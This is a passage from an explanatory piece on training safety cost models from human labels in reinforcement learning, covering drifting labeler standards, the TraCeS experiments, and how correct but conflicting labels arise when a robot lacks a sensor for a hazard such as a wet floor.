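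Labelers' standards can also change over time. Low and colleagues assume that the labeling rule stays reasonably consistent, and they warn that operators who become stricter during training may require recalibration. They point to experiments with a hidden limit of 50 instead of 25, in which TraCeS stayed under the limit on all four tasks. But the limit was fixed throughout each run, so these experiments don't show what happens if it changes during training.

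### Correct labels that conflict

Labels can contradict each other even when every labeler is right. Suppose the landing is wet on 10 of the robot's 100 crossings, and the robot skids on all 10. Labelers can see the water, so they label those 10 crossings unsafe and the other 90 safe. The robot has no sensor for water, so its cost model receives the same state with two different labels.

In *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues studied agents that learned in a simulator and lacked some feature that mattered in the real environment, so they couldn't distinguish safe situations from dangerous ones. The researchers treated an expert's feedback as noisy labels and trained a model to predict where an agent had such a blind spot. The agent could then ask for help there instead of acting on its own.

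Treating the conflicting labels as labeler error would be dangerous, because a majority vote would label the landing safe and the robot would skid on the one crossing in ten when the floor is wet. A model trained on the share of unsafe labels predicts a 10% risk, which is correct for a robot that can't detect water. With a cutoff of 0.05, that robot would always avoid the landing, even though the floor is dry on 90% of trips. More labels would only confirm the 10% estimate, but a moisture sensor would let the robot cross whenever the floor is dry.
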